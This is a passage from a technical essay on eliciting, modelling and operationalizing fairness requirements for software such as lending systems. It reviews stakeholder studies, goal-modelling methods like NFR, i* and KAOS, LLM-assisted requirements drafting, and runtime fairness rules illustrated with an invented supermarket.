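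This is close to what a requirements engineer needs, and it shows that people without training can produce it, although these participants had a lot of help. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes, and when the software could not express an idea, a researcher worked with the participant to structure it and wrote the code on the spot.

### How the question and the sample change the answer

Support for demographic parity ranges from overwhelming to almost nil across these studies:

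| Study | People asked | Task | Support for demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | 100 online workers per scenario | Pick the more discriminatory of two algorithms | Best match for 80% (crime) and 73% (cancer) |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 social workers, students and parents | Say whether a fair algorithm should satisfy it | 43.3% of answers |
| Luo and colleagues | 18 potential loan applicants | Rank eight measures after an explanation | Nobody's first choice |

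The studies differ in subject, sample and task, so it is impossible to tell how much each of these affected the results. But a bank that relied on only one study could misjudge what the public wants.

People can interpret the same question differently. Cheng and colleagues found that some participants took "should a fair algorithm have equal rates?" to mean "would equal rates be enough to make it fair?" Others thought the question was whether equal rates were necessary, or whether someone should force the algorithm to produce them. Two people could therefore hold the same view and give opposite answers. An interviewer can catch this by asking for reasons, but an online poll would only record a yes and a no.

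The stakes also affect how people weigh accuracy against equality. Srivastava and colleagues asked participants to choose between an algorithm that was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, one that was right for 86% of both, and one in between. Participants favored accuracy more for skin cancer than for flu, and more for jail terms than for bail.

People also tend to think a system is fairer when it has decided in their favour. For this reason, *I think this is fair* did not tell participants whether the system would have approved them. A bank that surveys its existing borrowers lacks this safeguard, because they all know the bank approved them.

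Srivastava and colleagues found that answers varied little by sex, age, education or politics, although 74% of their participants were liberals. Professional role may matter more. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research on lending in which data scientists favoured group measures of fairness while loan officers mainly favoured individual ones. Cheng and colleagues saw no difference between social workers and parents, but with 12 participants they could have detected only a very large one. They also recruited the parents through parent groups and their own social media, not through families the hotline had investigated.

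Researchers can also narrow the range of views after the interviews. *I think this is fair* began with 30 participants, but the analysis left out four because they judged fairness by which information the model should use rather than by its results. That is reasonable in a study of outcomes, but a bank that did the same would discard the opinions of more than one in ten stakeholders.

### Language models as a drafting aid

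Many people know what they want but struggle to write it as a requirement. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could help. Twenty-six software students and professionals in Germany each wrote five requirements for a new programming tool. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote the requirements using some background on the participant, who then compared the two versions.

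Participants generally preferred the revisions for clarity, readability, reasoning and fit with what they had meant, though fit improved the least. In 43% of cases, the revision added something important they had left out. They found factual or logical errors in only seven of the 130 revisions, but six of the 26 participants reported that the revisions lost some detail or meaning.

The study did not cover fairness requirements, and its findings may not apply to them. Filling in an unstated detail is helpful when the author would recognise it as their own. But if an applicant writes "I want the bank to treat me fairly" and the model returns a polished sentence about equal approval rates, it has substituted one definition of fairness that the applicant may not know is disputed. Inexperienced users may also be less likely to notice the change. In the study, the ten experienced participants reported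 six of the seven errors, and the 16 others reported one. It would be safer for the model to offer several readings of the applicant's sentence, each with an example of who would gain and who would lose.

### Settling disagreement

*EARN Fairness* is the most useful of these studies on what to do when people disagree, because the researchers deliberately mixed people with different preferences in each of three teams and told each team to agree on a measure.

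**Voting** is quick and easy to explain, but it doesn't always settle the question. One team used majority votes to discard the less popular options, then split three to three over the last two. Another team would accept only a unanimous vote and didn't get one. The result can also depend on how votes are counted. When Luo and colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity won with 36 points. Consistency came second with 23 points and counterfactual fairness third with 21, although more people had put counterfactual fairness first. A majority of applicants can also outvote the minority whom the fairness goal was meant to protect.

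**Averaging** works only for numbers, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups. The 18 participants' limits ranged from 0% to 30%, with a mean of 9.28%, but nobody has agreed to that mean as a compromise. If a bank adopted it as the limit and its system had a gap of exactly that size, nine of the 18 would still consider the system unfair by their own limits.

All three teams reached agreement through **negotiation**, each by combining measures. Two teams put conditional statistical parity first and kept individual measures as a backup. In one of these, a member suggested using the backup when an applicant complained. The third team reversed the order after a debate that two people dominated. In one team, nobody changed their mind even after everyone had explained their preferences.

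These agreements were also easier to reach than a bank's would be, because the teams had to choose measures but not a common limit, and no participant represented the bank or had to pay for the result. Adding a second measure can postpone a conflict instead of resolving it, because a system may be unable to satisfy both.

**Decision by an accountable owner**, as in FairBridge, always produces an answer and gives applicants and regulators someone to hold responsible. The owner can also rule out options that the law forbids, however popular they are. But the owner works for the bank, which has its own interest in the outcome.

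For a lender, the most defensible approach is probably to have a mixed group negotiate first, then have a named manager decide and publish the reasons. Votes and averages can inform the decision by showing how far apart people are. The manager should record the rejected views as well as the chosen one, because some applicants will still hold them when the system is in use.

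## Breaking the goal down in a goal model

Suppose the bank's manager has heard the negotiating group and decided that the bank should approve good borrowers from every ethnic group at equal rates, charge everyone the same prices, and let refused applicants appeal. Developers can't build this directly, because each part leaves choices open. The team uses a goal model to make these choices one at a time and record them, so someone who later objects to the system can find the decision they disagree with.

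### How the NFR Framework refines a softgoal

In *The NFR Framework in Action*, every softgoal has a type, such as security, and a topic, such as customer accounts, and the developer can decompose either one. The earlier split of security into integrity, confidentiality and availability decomposes the type, while splitting accounts into gold and regular ones decomposes the topic. For "fair lending to applicants", a team might split the type into fair decisions, fair terms and a chance to contest a refusal, and the topic into new and existing customers. Both splits are legitimate, but a team that used only the split by customer might overlook interest rates.

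The developer continues until the graph contains design options that someone could implement. An AND link means that the parent needs all its children, and an OR link means that any one of them is enough. The other links have a direction and a strength:

- **Make:** the child is enough to satisfice the parent.
- **Help:** the child gives the parent partial support.
- **Hurt:** the child counts partly against the parent.
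- **Break:** the child is enough to defeat the parent.

One option often affects several softgoals. In the chapter's example of a credit-card system, checking users against eligibility rules protects confidentiality but slows the system down. Developers can look up such side effects in catalogues, which may also remind them of softgoals they have left out. For instance, asking users for additional identification makes the system less user-friendly, and the original graph did not include user-friendliness.

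Developers record their reasons as claims, which they attach to links or choices. In the example, the developer keeps the eligibility check and adds the claim that, once optimized, it "will not hurt response time much".

To evaluate a design, the developer labels each chosen option "satisficed" and each rejected one "denied", then works up the graph. Roughly, a positive link passes the child's label to the parent and a negative link reverses it. If the children give the parent conflicting labels, the developer chooses the parent's label. In the example, response time has two children that help it and one that hurts it, and the developer labels it satisficed because of the claim about optimization. The developer can also overrule any label the procedure calculates.

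### A small graph for fair lending

An invented graph for the bank could have "fair lending" at the top, with AND links to fair decisions, fair terms and a chance to contest. Below these are five design options:

| Design option | Choice | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Equalize approval rates between ethnic groups among applicants who would repay | Chosen | Helps fair decisions |
| Use postcode in the risk score | Chosen | Hurts fair decisions, helps accurate scores |
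| Apply one published price list to everyone | Chosen | Makes fair terms |
| Let refused applicants appeal to a loan officer | Chosen | Makes a chance to contest, hurts fast decisions |
| Treat the software's decision as final | Rejected | Breaks a chance to contest, helps fast decisions |

The price list and the right of appeal each satisfice their parent goal. "Fair decisions" has one child that supports it, equal approval rates, and one that counts against it, the use of postcodes, because a postcode can be a proxy for ethnicity. The developer might add the claim "equal approval rates cancel out any bias from postcodes" and label "fair decisions" satisficed. All three sub-goals of "fair lending" are then labelled satisficed, so "fair lending" is too.

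A colleague might reject the claim, since the rates can be equal overall while individual good borrowers still lose out because of where they live. If the colleague labels "fair decisions" as denied, the AND link means that "fair lending" is also denied. The two developers agree on every design option and every link but reach opposite conclusions. They now know their disagreement is about postcodes, which the bank can investigate.

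Replacing the appeal with final decisions by the software would have a more drastic effect. In RE-Tools, a program for drawing and evaluating such graphs, choosing an option with a break link marks its parent goal as denied. The applicant would have no chance to contest, and fair lending would fail whatever the approval rates were, because the team put the chance to contest under an AND link. A team that considered appeals desirable but not essential would have used a "help" link.

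### When beliefs about society decide the measure

The claim about postcodes concerns how the software behaves, but claims about society can affect which fairness measure a team supports. "Toward a Goal-Oriented Argumentation Approach for Fair ML Measures Using i*" (Sothilingam and Yu, 2023) shows this with an i* model of a college-admissions case from Reuben Binns. Binns argues that individual and group fairness are not fundamentally in conflict, and that the apparent conflict comes from assumptions people make before they choose a measure. The model represents these assumptions as beliefs, which play the same role in i* as claims do in the NFR Framework.

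The groups in the case differ in their graduation rates and in their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. If the college believes neither group is at a systemic disadvantage, the model supports treating the groups equally. If it believes factors outside the applicants' control cause the differences, the model supports special treatment for the disadvantaged group. Individual and group measures are available in both cases, but the college can choose an appropriate one only after deciding which belief to accept.

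Three further beliefs support the view that there is no systemic disadvantage: structural discrimination does not explain the disparities, personal study habits explain them, and insufficient preparation explains them. AND links connect these beliefs, so only all three together fully support the view.

Suppose the college then discovers that the gap in scores almost disappears among applicants from equally well-funded schools. The belief about study habits no longer holds, and the belief that there is no systemic disadvantage loses its support. Under Sothilingam and Yu's rule, overturning a belief also invalidates the alternative it supports, so the college has to reconsider the goal of equal treatment and the measure it chose for that goal, even if the software still passes every test of the old measure.

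Similarly, a bank might blame one group's higher default rate on careless spending, and so check only that a given risk score corresponds to the same chance of default in every group. If it then found that its own branches had charged that group more interest, making the loans harder to repay, it could no longer justify relying on that check alone.

The model links cause to remedy too directly. A bank could accept that past discrimination explains a difference in default rates and still argue that putting it right is the government's job. Evidence about causes would not settle who is responsible, so the team should record its belief about responsibility separately, where people can challenge it on its own. Differences between groups also tend to have several causes, so a new finding may weaken a belief about a cause without overturning it.

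### The KAOS test of a refinement

KAOS has a stricter way to check whether sub-goals really add up to their parent. Axel van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, gives three conditions for correctly refining a goal $G$ into sub-goals $G_1, \dots, G_n$, where $Dom$ stands for the relevant facts about the domain:

$$\{G_1, \dots, G_n, Dom\} \models G \quad \text{(completeness)}$$

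$$\{G_1, \dots, G_n, Dom\} \not\models \text{false} \quad \text{(consistency)}$$

$$\{\textstyle\bigwedge_{j \neq i} G_j, Dom\} \not\models G \quad \text{for each } i \quad \text{(minimality)}$$

The symbol $\models$ means that whenever everything on the left is true, the statement on the right is also true. The sub-goals and domain facts must together guarantee the parent goal. They must not contradict each other, because contradictory statements imply everything, including the parent goal. The guarantee must also fail if the analyst removes any one sub-goal.

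One of van Lamsweerde's examples is the goal that a train should move on to the next block of track. An analyst refines it into two sub-goals: the signal will change to "go", and a train with a "go" signal will move on. A program that searches for counterexamples found that these are not enough, because the train could go back to the previous block before the signal changes. The missing sub-goal is that the train must wait where it is until the signal changes.

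The test also works for lending if the parent goal is precise, such as "the bank approves women and men who would repay at equal rates". Two sub-goals together imply this goal: the software recommends approving these women and men at equal rates, and loan officers follow every recommendation. The second is the assumption from the earlier lending example. Van Lamsweerde calls this kind of sub-goal an expectation because the software cannot enforce it.

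If the analyst added the sub-goal "loan officers attend a course on discrimination law", the refinement would fail the minimality condition, because the other two sub-goals already guarantee the result. If the bank's fraud rules required officers to refuse some applicants whom the software recommends, the refinement would be inconsistent, because officers could not follow both the rules and every recommendation.

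To apply the test to the parent goal "lending is fair", the analyst needs a formal statement of that goal on the right of the symbol, and people have not agreed on one. Van Lamsweerde limits the test to goals that are not soft. The analyst can replace "fair" with "equal approval rates among good borrowers" and test everything below that point, but that replacement is itself an untested refinement. The analyst therefore still has to judge whether the sub-goals cover everything that matters about fairness.

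Without a formal definition, the team can still look for counterexamples by asking stakeholders to imagine a bank that meets every sub-goal but treats people unfairly. In the small lending graph, the bank could satisfy all three sub-goals and advertise its loans only in wealthy districts. An applicants' group might see this as a missing sub-goal, while the bank might say that its marketing is a separate matter. Failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the list is complete. Similarly, Van Lamsweerde notes that a software search limited to a small number of objects and steps can show that a goal model has faults but not that it has none.

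### Measuring partial satisfaction

Labels such as "satisficed" are also rough. Van Lamsweerde's *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options* shows this with meeting-scheduling software, which can find out when people are free by emailing them, reading their electronic diaries or assuming default working days. Under his cautious rules, a satisficed child on a "help" link gives its parent only inconclusive support. Email and electronic diaries both end up labelled "undetermined" at the top of the graph, which is little help in choosing between them.

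In 2004, Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Reasoning about Partial Goal Satisfaction for Requirements and Design Engineering*, proposed replacing such labels with measurements. They also criticize the common practice of giving softgoals numerical scores, because nobody can say what it means for "fast intervention" to be satisfied to a degree of 0.7. Their method has three parts:

1. A *quality variable* is a quantity that people can observe in the world. For the goal that an ambulance should reach every urgent incident within 14 minutes, it is the time from the first call to the first ambulance's arrival.
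2. An *objective function* summarizes the variable and has a target. British standards for ambulances called for arrival within 8 minutes in 50% of cases and within 14 minutes in 95%.
3. A *refinement equation* links the variable to those of the sub-goals. Response time is the time taken to send an ambulance, plus the expected journey time, plus any delay on the way.

Analysts can then compare designs. Using plausible but invented figures for the London ambulance service, Letier and van Lamsweerde calculated that the old paper-based system would reach 84% of incidents within 14 minutes. Automating call-taking and the choice of ambulance would raise this to 93%, and also automating the instructions to crews would raise it to 95%. If errors in the records of available ambulances and failures to mobilize ambulances became more common, the most automated system would reach only 90%. Letier and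 van Lamsweerde treat these numbers as a guide to which design is better, not as accurate forecasts. The service can check the estimates once the system is in use.

The method answers part of the objection about fairness. A team doesn't have to call lending simply fair or unfair, because it can measure how far the approval rates are from equal. The refinement equations are useful too. If loan officers never approve anyone whom the software rejects, then for good borrowers in each group

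$$P(\text{bank approves}) = P(\text{software recommends}) \times P(\text{officer agrees})$$

Suppose the software recommends 75% of good borrowers in both groups, and officers agree with 98% of the recommendations for men but 92% of those for women. The bank then approves 73.5% of the men and 69% of the women. This gap of 4.5 percentage points is more than twice the two-point limit from the earlier example, even though the software's recommendations have no gap. The bank would meet the limit only if the officers' agreement rates differed by less than about 2.7 points.

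But the team has to choose a quality variable before it can do any of this. People may argue about whether to judge an ambulance service by its average response time or by the share of arrivals within 14 minutes, but they all want ambulances to arrive sooner. In lending, they disagree about which gap in approval rates between groups to reduce. A bank can reduce the gap among applicants who would repay while increasing the gap among all applicants, which one side would see as progress and the other as a setback. The bank also can't observe the first gap directly, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

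Letier and van Lamsweerde warn that the wrong objective function can lead to wrong decisions. An ambulance service could meet the target of reaching 95% of incidents within 14 minutes and still be unfair if most of the late arrivals were in one poor district. Their method measures partial satisfaction well once people have agreed on what counts as satisfaction, but it can't produce that agreement.

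### Weights and agreement as alternatives

Van Lamsweerde's simpler method for the meeting scheduler gives each softgoal a weight and each option a score, and adds up the weighted scores. Accurate information about when people are free has a weight of 0.5, speed has 0.3, and two lesser softgoals have 0.1 each. Email comes first with 0.73, ahead of electronic diaries with 0.55 and default days with 0.46. But if accuracy and speed swap weights, electronic diaries come first with 0.67 and email scores 0.65. A bank that used this method for fairness would have to justify its weights to people who might lose from them. Adding up the scores also lets a large enough gain in speed make up for any loss of fairness, which some applicants would reject whatever the weights were.

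Another option is to measure whether people agree that a system is fair. In *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology* (2014), Li, Horkoff and colleagues turn vague requirements into measurable constraints, so that an "acceptable" time for a file search becomes at most eight seconds. For subjective qualities, such as whether an interface is appealing, they add a measure of how far observers agree that the system meets the requirement. A bank's requirement could be that at least 80% of a panel of applicants judge a sample of its decisions to be fair.

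Such a requirement is measurable without a formula for fairness, but it has the weaknesses of surveys and majority votes. The bank would at least need to check each group's answers separately, in case the fifth who disagreed were the people the decisions harmed.

### Values, norms and design requirements

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's value hierarchy is a looser way to break down a goal, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the links between the levels as "for the sake of" relations rather than deductions. For example, a bank might list the main reasons in every refusal letter for the sake of the norm that applicants should understand decisions, and uphold that norm for the sake of fairness.

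In KAOS, this would be an incomplete refinement, because an applicant could read the reasons and still not understand them. A value hierarchy allows it, since the designer only has to explain what each requirement is for. Asking for an explanation suits fairness better than demanding proof, but it makes omissions harder to notice, because a requirement can serve a value and still cover only a small part of it.

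Lazo tries to reduce this risk with a ready-made hierarchy based on research into fairness in organizations. It divides fairness into four dimensions:

- distributive, which concerns who gets what;
- procedural, which concerns how the decision is made;
- informational, which concerns what people learn about it;
- interpersonal, which concerns how they are treated along the way.

Below these are 36 norms. Most of the formulas in the bank's discussions so far concern only the distributive dimension.

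Lazo tested a prototype of the method on 12 participants, who designed and audited a hypothetical system for loan decisions. They found it useful for both tasks, especially for reflecting on fairness, although their ratings of its usefulness declined during the tasks. On average, they wrote 3.75 requirements each, far fewer than the 36 norms. One requirement can serve several norms, and the exercise was too short to produce a full specification, but the result suggests that a comprehensive list of norms does not by itself lead to comprehensive requirements. We also can't tell from the participants' opinions whether applicants would have considered the resulting systems fair.

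### Finding conflicts between goals

In van Lamsweerde's account of goal models, precise goals conflict when a system cannot satisfy them together, and a softgoal conflicts with another goal when it contributes negatively to that goal. In the lending graph, the right of appeal creates a conflict between the chance to contest and fast decisions. Such conflicts are easy to see when both goals are linked to the same design option, but harder to spot when the design decisions are made by different people or at different times.

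Sothilingam, Pant and Yu, in *Managing Trade-offs in the Nested Iterative Cycles of Responsible AI* (2024), trace conflicts across the stages of building a model. For example, principal component analysis, which compresses many variables into a few before training, can preserve one group's data less accurately than another's and so make the final predictions less fair. A team that considered fairness only when choosing a measure would look for the cause in the wrong place. Sothilingam and colleagues therefore attach indicators with thresholds to the goals, and mark the points in the process at which the team collects information or adjusts a setting.

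*Managing Collaborative Decision-Making and Trade-offs in ML Development* (Sothilingam and Yu, 2024) models a conflict between two colleagues. One is responsible for fairness and chooses equalized odds. The other is responsible for performance and judges the ML model by its F1 score, which combines two aspects of accuracy in one number. The fairness specialist's own goal is marked as met, but the softgoal of balanced errors across groups fails because it depends on the other person's choice. When both switch to other measures, their shared goals are met, but the ML model does worse at reducing false positives. These results come from links the modellers drew themselves, and Sothilingam and Yu leave empirical testing to future work.

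Ramadan and colleagues have looked for conflicts between requirements in process models, which are diagrams of who does what, in what order and with which data. Analysts mark the steps with requirements for security, fairness and data minimization (collecting and revealing no more personal data than necessary). Software then searches the diagram for patterns that signal a conflict. At a bank, for example, auditors may need applicants' ethnicity to compare approval rates, while a data-minimization requirement keeps applicants anonymous at the same step.

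A process model suits this because it shows where data goes, which a goal model usually does not. But the software can find only the kinds of conflict that someone has described in advance, and people still have to decide which requirement should take priority.

### Goal models written by language models

Drawing a goal model from interviews is slow work, and Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025), in *Generative Goal Modeling*, tested whether GPT-4o could do it. Their material came from interviews in which students asked one another about everyday web applications such as email and online shopping. The method works as follows:

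1. The model extracts goals from the transcript and identifies the words that each goal came from. It does this ten times, because it may miss a goal on one attempt and find it on another.
2. Software groups similar goals together and picks one at random from each group, to remove duplicates.
3. The model links the remaining goals into a hierarchy, adding a few implied goals where they help to group the others.

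The model found 62.0% of the goals that people found in the same transcripts. It traced goals to the right words with 98.7% accuracy, and human judges considered 72.2% of its refinement links correct. The tested version dates from August 2024, so current models would probably do better.

The study did not cover fairness, where the second step could cause particular trouble. Sharfuddin and Breaux found that around 80% of the groups contained one goal in different words, but others mixed separate needs, such as searching emails and unsending them. "Equal approval rates" and "equal approval rates among people who would repay" are worded similarly but express conflicting ideas of fairness. If the software put them in the same group, one would be dropped at random, and the finished goal model would not show that the stakeholders had disagreed.

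The tracing is more promising because an analyst could use it to link every goal in the graph to the words of the applicant or manager who wanted it, and to spot goals that nobody had asked for. For a disputed goal, the analyst should keep all the versions and let the people who expressed them check their wording before anyone combines them.

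## Turning fairness policies into rules about resources

Even the lowest level of a goal model can omit details a developer needs. One design option in the small lending graph was to let refused applicants appeal to a loan officer. The graph leaves out how soon they must appeal and what happens when more appeals arrive than the officers have time to read. These details depend on resources, here the officers' working hours, and may change once the software is in use.

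Farahani and colleagues designed their adaptive fairness method for cases where fairness requirements change often. Teams usually respond to a change by rebuilding the software or adjusting it by hand, and the researchers consider both impractical in these cases. They propose writing each fairness policy as a rule that the software can evaluate while it runs, and recording which requirement the rule serves. The software could then switch between ways of meeting a requirement and detect when one requirement interferes with another.

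### The (s, p, r) form

Under this method, a fairness requirement is a policy that a stakeholder sets for the use of some resource. A resource is any piece of data that represents something in the world, such as a shopper, an item or an order. The team refines general requirements until they become operational fairness requirements, each written as $(s, p, r)$, where $s$ stands for the stakeholders, $p$ for the policy and $r$ for the resources. The policy consists of rules, which are conditions on the resources, and actions, which describe what the system does with the resources when the conditions hold.

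The example is the invented supermarket from the discussion of subjective, uncertain and variable requirements. It has four requirements:

- **FR0:** shoppers have equal access to items.
- **FR1:** elderly shoppers have priority between 10 am and 1 pm on working days.
- **FR2:** nobody buys more than 20 items per trip.
- **FR3:** the supermarket sells health-related items without restriction.

Farahani and colleagues work out FR1 in the most detail. During the priority hours, the system can either remove an item that a younger shopper has just selected or redirect that shopper out of the online shop. Each option becomes an operational requirement:

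$$ofr_1 = (s_1, p_1, \{\text{Shopper}, \text{Order}\})$$

$$ofr_2 = (s_1, p_2, \{\text{Shopper}\})$$

Here $s_1$ covers the supermarket, which set the requirement, and the shoppers and government, whom it affects. Both policies use the same rule:

$$10 < \text{Date.time} < 13 \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Shopper.age} < 65$$

The action in $p_1$ is to remove the item, and the action in $p_2$ is to redirect the shopper.

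This rule is much easier to check than "elderly shoppers have priority". A tester can log in at 11 am, once as a 40-year-old and once as a 70-year-old, and see whether the system turns away only the 40-year-old. The rule also makes explicit the choices that the original sentence left open. "Elderly" now means 65 or over, and "priority" means turning younger people away, although the supermarket could have moved older shoppers to the front of the queue instead.

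Some of these choices look like mistakes, so a system could follow the rule perfectly and still treat shoppers unfairly. The rule doesn't mention working days, so it would also turn younger shoppers away on Sundays, when FR0 entitles them to equal access. The supermarket introduced priority hours because some people had poor internet connections or were unused to online shopping. Age is only a rough stand-in for either problem, and a 50-year-old with a bad connection gets no help.

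### Three linked models

The method keeps its information in three models, all drawn in the notation of KAOS:

- The **requirements model** is a goal model. General goals, such as equal access to items and priority for protected groups, are at the top, with FR0 to FR3 below them and the operational requirements at the bottom. It also records who set each requirement and whom it affects.
- The **operations model** contains the rules and actions for each operational requirement, with links to the resources they use.
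- The **resources model** shows the resources and how they relate to one another, for example which shopper placed an order.

An analyst, or the software itself, can follow the links between the models from one requirement down to the resources it needs, then back up to every other requirement that uses those resources.

### Which requirements conflict

The four requirements form six pairs, and three of the pairs conflict:

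| Pair | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FR0 and FR1 | Conflict | At 11 am, a 70-year-old can shop and a 40-year-old cannot |
| FR1 and FR3 | Conflict | A 40-year-old wants to buy medicine at 11 am |
| FR2 and FR3 | Conflict | A shopper with 20 items adds medicine |
| FR0 and FR2 | Compatible | The same limit applies to everyone |
| FR0 and FR3 | Compatible | Everyone can buy health items freely |
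| FR1 and FR2 | FR2 helps | Smaller orders free up capacity, so the supermarket can shorten the priority hours |

Dropping FR0 would remove the first conflict, but Farahani and colleagues advise against it because FR0 covers situations that FR1 doesn't, such as shopping in the afternoon.

### How shared resources reveal a conflict

These conflicts are easy to spot among four requirements, but a real shop might have dozens, written by different departments. The links between the models are meant to help find conflicts in these longer lists. Suppose the system finds that it is failing to meet FR3. The operation for FR3 and the operation that removes items from younger shoppers' baskets both use the Order resource. Tracing the removal operation back through the models leads to FR1, which may be why FR3 is failing.

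FR1 affects some shoppers and FR3 affects all of them, and this overlap in stakeholders also makes a conflict more likely.

Neither clue proves a conflict. One operation might count the items in an order while another adds up the price, without affecting each other. To reduce false alarms, Farahani and colleagues suggest letting the system ignore a shared resource if both operations serve similar goals, since they will usually follow the same strategy. But this could hide real conflicts. For example, FR2 and FR3 could both come under "equal access to items", yet they still clash when the shopper's 21st item is a box of painkillers.

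### Removing an item or redirecting the shopper

Shared resources also guide the choice between the two ways of meeting FR1, removing an item or redirecting the shopper. If the system already satisfies FR3, removing an item changes the Order, which the operation for FR3 also uses. Redirecting the shopper interferes less because it affects only the Shopper resource, which no satisfied requirement in the example depends on. Farahani and colleagues call it the safest option.

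Redirecting may be the worse of the two for the shopper. A 40-year-old who is redirected at 11 am can't buy anything, including medicine, so FR3 fails just as it would if the system had taken the medicine out of the basket. The check misses this because redirecting only stops the shopper from placing a new order, and the existing orders don't change. The system could catch the problem by also following the link between shoppers and their orders in the resources model. But almost everything in a shop is linked to a shopper, so a check that followed all such links would raise many more false alarms.

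Removing items is also easier to limit than redirecting shoppers, an advantage that counting resources does not show. A developer could add a condition to the rule so that the system removes only items unrelated to health. Younger shoppers could then buy only medicine during the priority hours, which would satisfy FR3 and preserve most of the benefit of FR1. Redirected shoppers could not buy even medicine, because they would have left the site.

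### The adaptation loop at 11 am

The rules and models are meant to work inside MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge), a standard design for software that adjusts itself while it runs. The three models supply the knowledge. The published example is set at 3 pm, outside the priority hours, so this version moves it to 11 am on a Tuesday. In it, a 40-year-old adds cough medicine to the basket.

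1. **Monitor.** The software reads the time, the shopper's age and the type of item, and evaluates the rules. The conditions for FR1 hold, and FR3 applies because the item is health-related.
2. **Analyse.** The software checks which requirements are unsatisfied and why. Selling the medicine would break FR1, and refusing to sell it would break FR3. The shared Order resource and the overlapping groups of shoppers both point to this conflict.
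3. **Plan.** If the software is to satisfy FR1, it compares the two operations and picks redirecting because it shares fewer resources with other requirements.
4. **Execute.** The software redirects the shopper. If the plan included both actions, their order would matter, since the software could not remove an item from the basket of someone who had already left. But the requirements model shows the operations as alternatives under an OR link, so one is enough.

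Farahani and colleagues see no need for a remedy if FR3 fails because the software is deliberately enforcing FR1. This is hard to accept when FR3 comes from the government and FR1 from the supermarket, which presumably can't overrule a government order to protect its own priority hours. The tuple records the stakeholders behind each requirement but not whose requirement takes precedence. A bank would need to record precedence too, because some of its fairness requirements come from the law and others from its own managers.

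### Does the method leave the goal level?

Farahani and colleagues assume that people have already elicited the fairness requirements precisely and refined them into operational ones, so their method starts after the interviews, the negotiation and most of the goal modelling. They illustrated it only with the invented supermarket and did not specify the techniques that would carry out the adaptation. This is fairly typical of the field. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 studies and found little collaboration with industry and low to medium technology readiness (how close an invention is to practical use).

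The 2021 paper ends with its own list of open problems:

- **Language.** Engineers still need a way to describe requirements that are incomplete and changing but also precise.
- **Refinement.** More research is needed on turning subjective and uncertain requirements into operational ones while the system runs.
- **Time.** The 20-item limit may be fair during a pandemic but discriminate against some groups in the long term, perhaps large families.
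- **Scale.** The number of possible influences grows quickly. Four requirements form six pairs, but 40 form 780.
- **Side effects.** A rule about age requires the shop to collect people's ages, which some may see as an invasion of privacy. Checking each shopper's past purchases could slow the system down.

Ramadan and colleagues are more critical of the method, which they describe as a way of eliciting fairness requirements. They conclude that its results may be subjective and uncertain because they "remain on the goal level".

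That verdict is too strong as a description of what the method produces. The rule for FR1 specifies a time window, an age limit and an action, so it is not a goal, and two testers who checked it would get the same answer. Ramadan and colleagues attribute their verdict partly to the 2021 paper, but that paper calls fairness requirements in general "subjective" and "uncertain" and has a separate category for operational ones. Younger shoppers can still object to the rule, as they could to any fairness requirement.

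The verdict is fairer when applied to the process. Farahani and colleagues do not explain how a team gets from "elderly" to 65, or why "priority" should mean excluding everyone else. They provide a template for the finished requirement but no procedure for filling it in, and they acknowledge part of this gap in their second open problem. The gap remained in August 2026, when *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) described explicit translations of fairness risks into requirements-level controls as still scarce.

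### Later work on rules and values

The nearest successor is *Values@Runtime* (Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues, 2023), which shares two researchers with the earlier work, Amel Bennaceur and Bashar Nuseibeh. It puts the same kind of loop into a working mobile app for buying food. Users state what they care about under three headings: culture, sustainability and social good. They also choose what each value means in practice, for example that food should travel no more than 1,500 miles. The app scores products against these values, compares the scores with what the user buys, and recommends alternatives. Users can follow the advice, ignore it or revise their stated values.

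The app shows that people can refine a vague value while using a system, which is close to what the 2021 paper called for. But it deals with one person's values at a time and leaves the decision to that person, so it avoids the hardest part of the supermarket example, where the government and the supermarket give the software opposite orders.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct way to find conflicts, which compares what rules require and not just which resources they use. Software translates a goal model into rules of the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional exceptions that begin with "unless". A program then searches for situations in which one rule requires a response that another forbids.

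In the supermarket example, one rule might be "when a shopper under 65 adds an item during priority hours, then redirect the shopper", and another "when a shopper adds a health-related item, then sell it". If the developer also states that the system cannot sell to someone it has redirected, the program should find the conflict that the resource check missed. The developer could then add "unless the item is health-related" to the first rule.

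Silva Junior and colleagues tried their approach on a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. When a patient switched from full to partial monitoring while the system was tracking them outdoors, the program found that one rule required tracking to stop and another required it to continue. Two requirements experts and the system's engineer then agreed to keep the sensors running, anonymize the data and change how the system transmits it. They also removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking. No patient took part in the session, even though patients' consent was at stake.

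Neither of these projects cites the 2021 paper, so they are parallel work more than tests of the (s, p, r) form. The same is true of *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a research agenda but no concrete solution. It separates "hard ethics", fixed limits such as law and safety, from "soft ethics", the choices that remain within those limits. This distinction would help with the ranking problem, since the supermarket could treat FR3 as a fixed limit and adjust its own priority hours around it. But when two stakeholders disagree within the limits, the software would have to negotiate between them while it runs, which Autili and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

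### Rules and results

An operational fairness requirement specifies what the system does, but not what should result. The supermarket's software could enforce the priority hours perfectly, and pass any evaluation of that rule, while most older shoppers still failed to get their groceries, perhaps because the website was too hard to use.

Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, start from the results instead. They describe an outcome $O$ as a set of pairs that records which person receives which resource. With $A$ for the people and $R$ for the resources, a fairness measure is a function that gives every possible outcome a score from 0 to 1:

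$$f : \mathcal{P}(A \times R) \to [0, 1]$$

The symbol $\mathcal{P}(A \times R)$ stands for all possible sets of such pairs. In the simplest case, the score is 1 if the outcome is fair and 0 if it is unfair.

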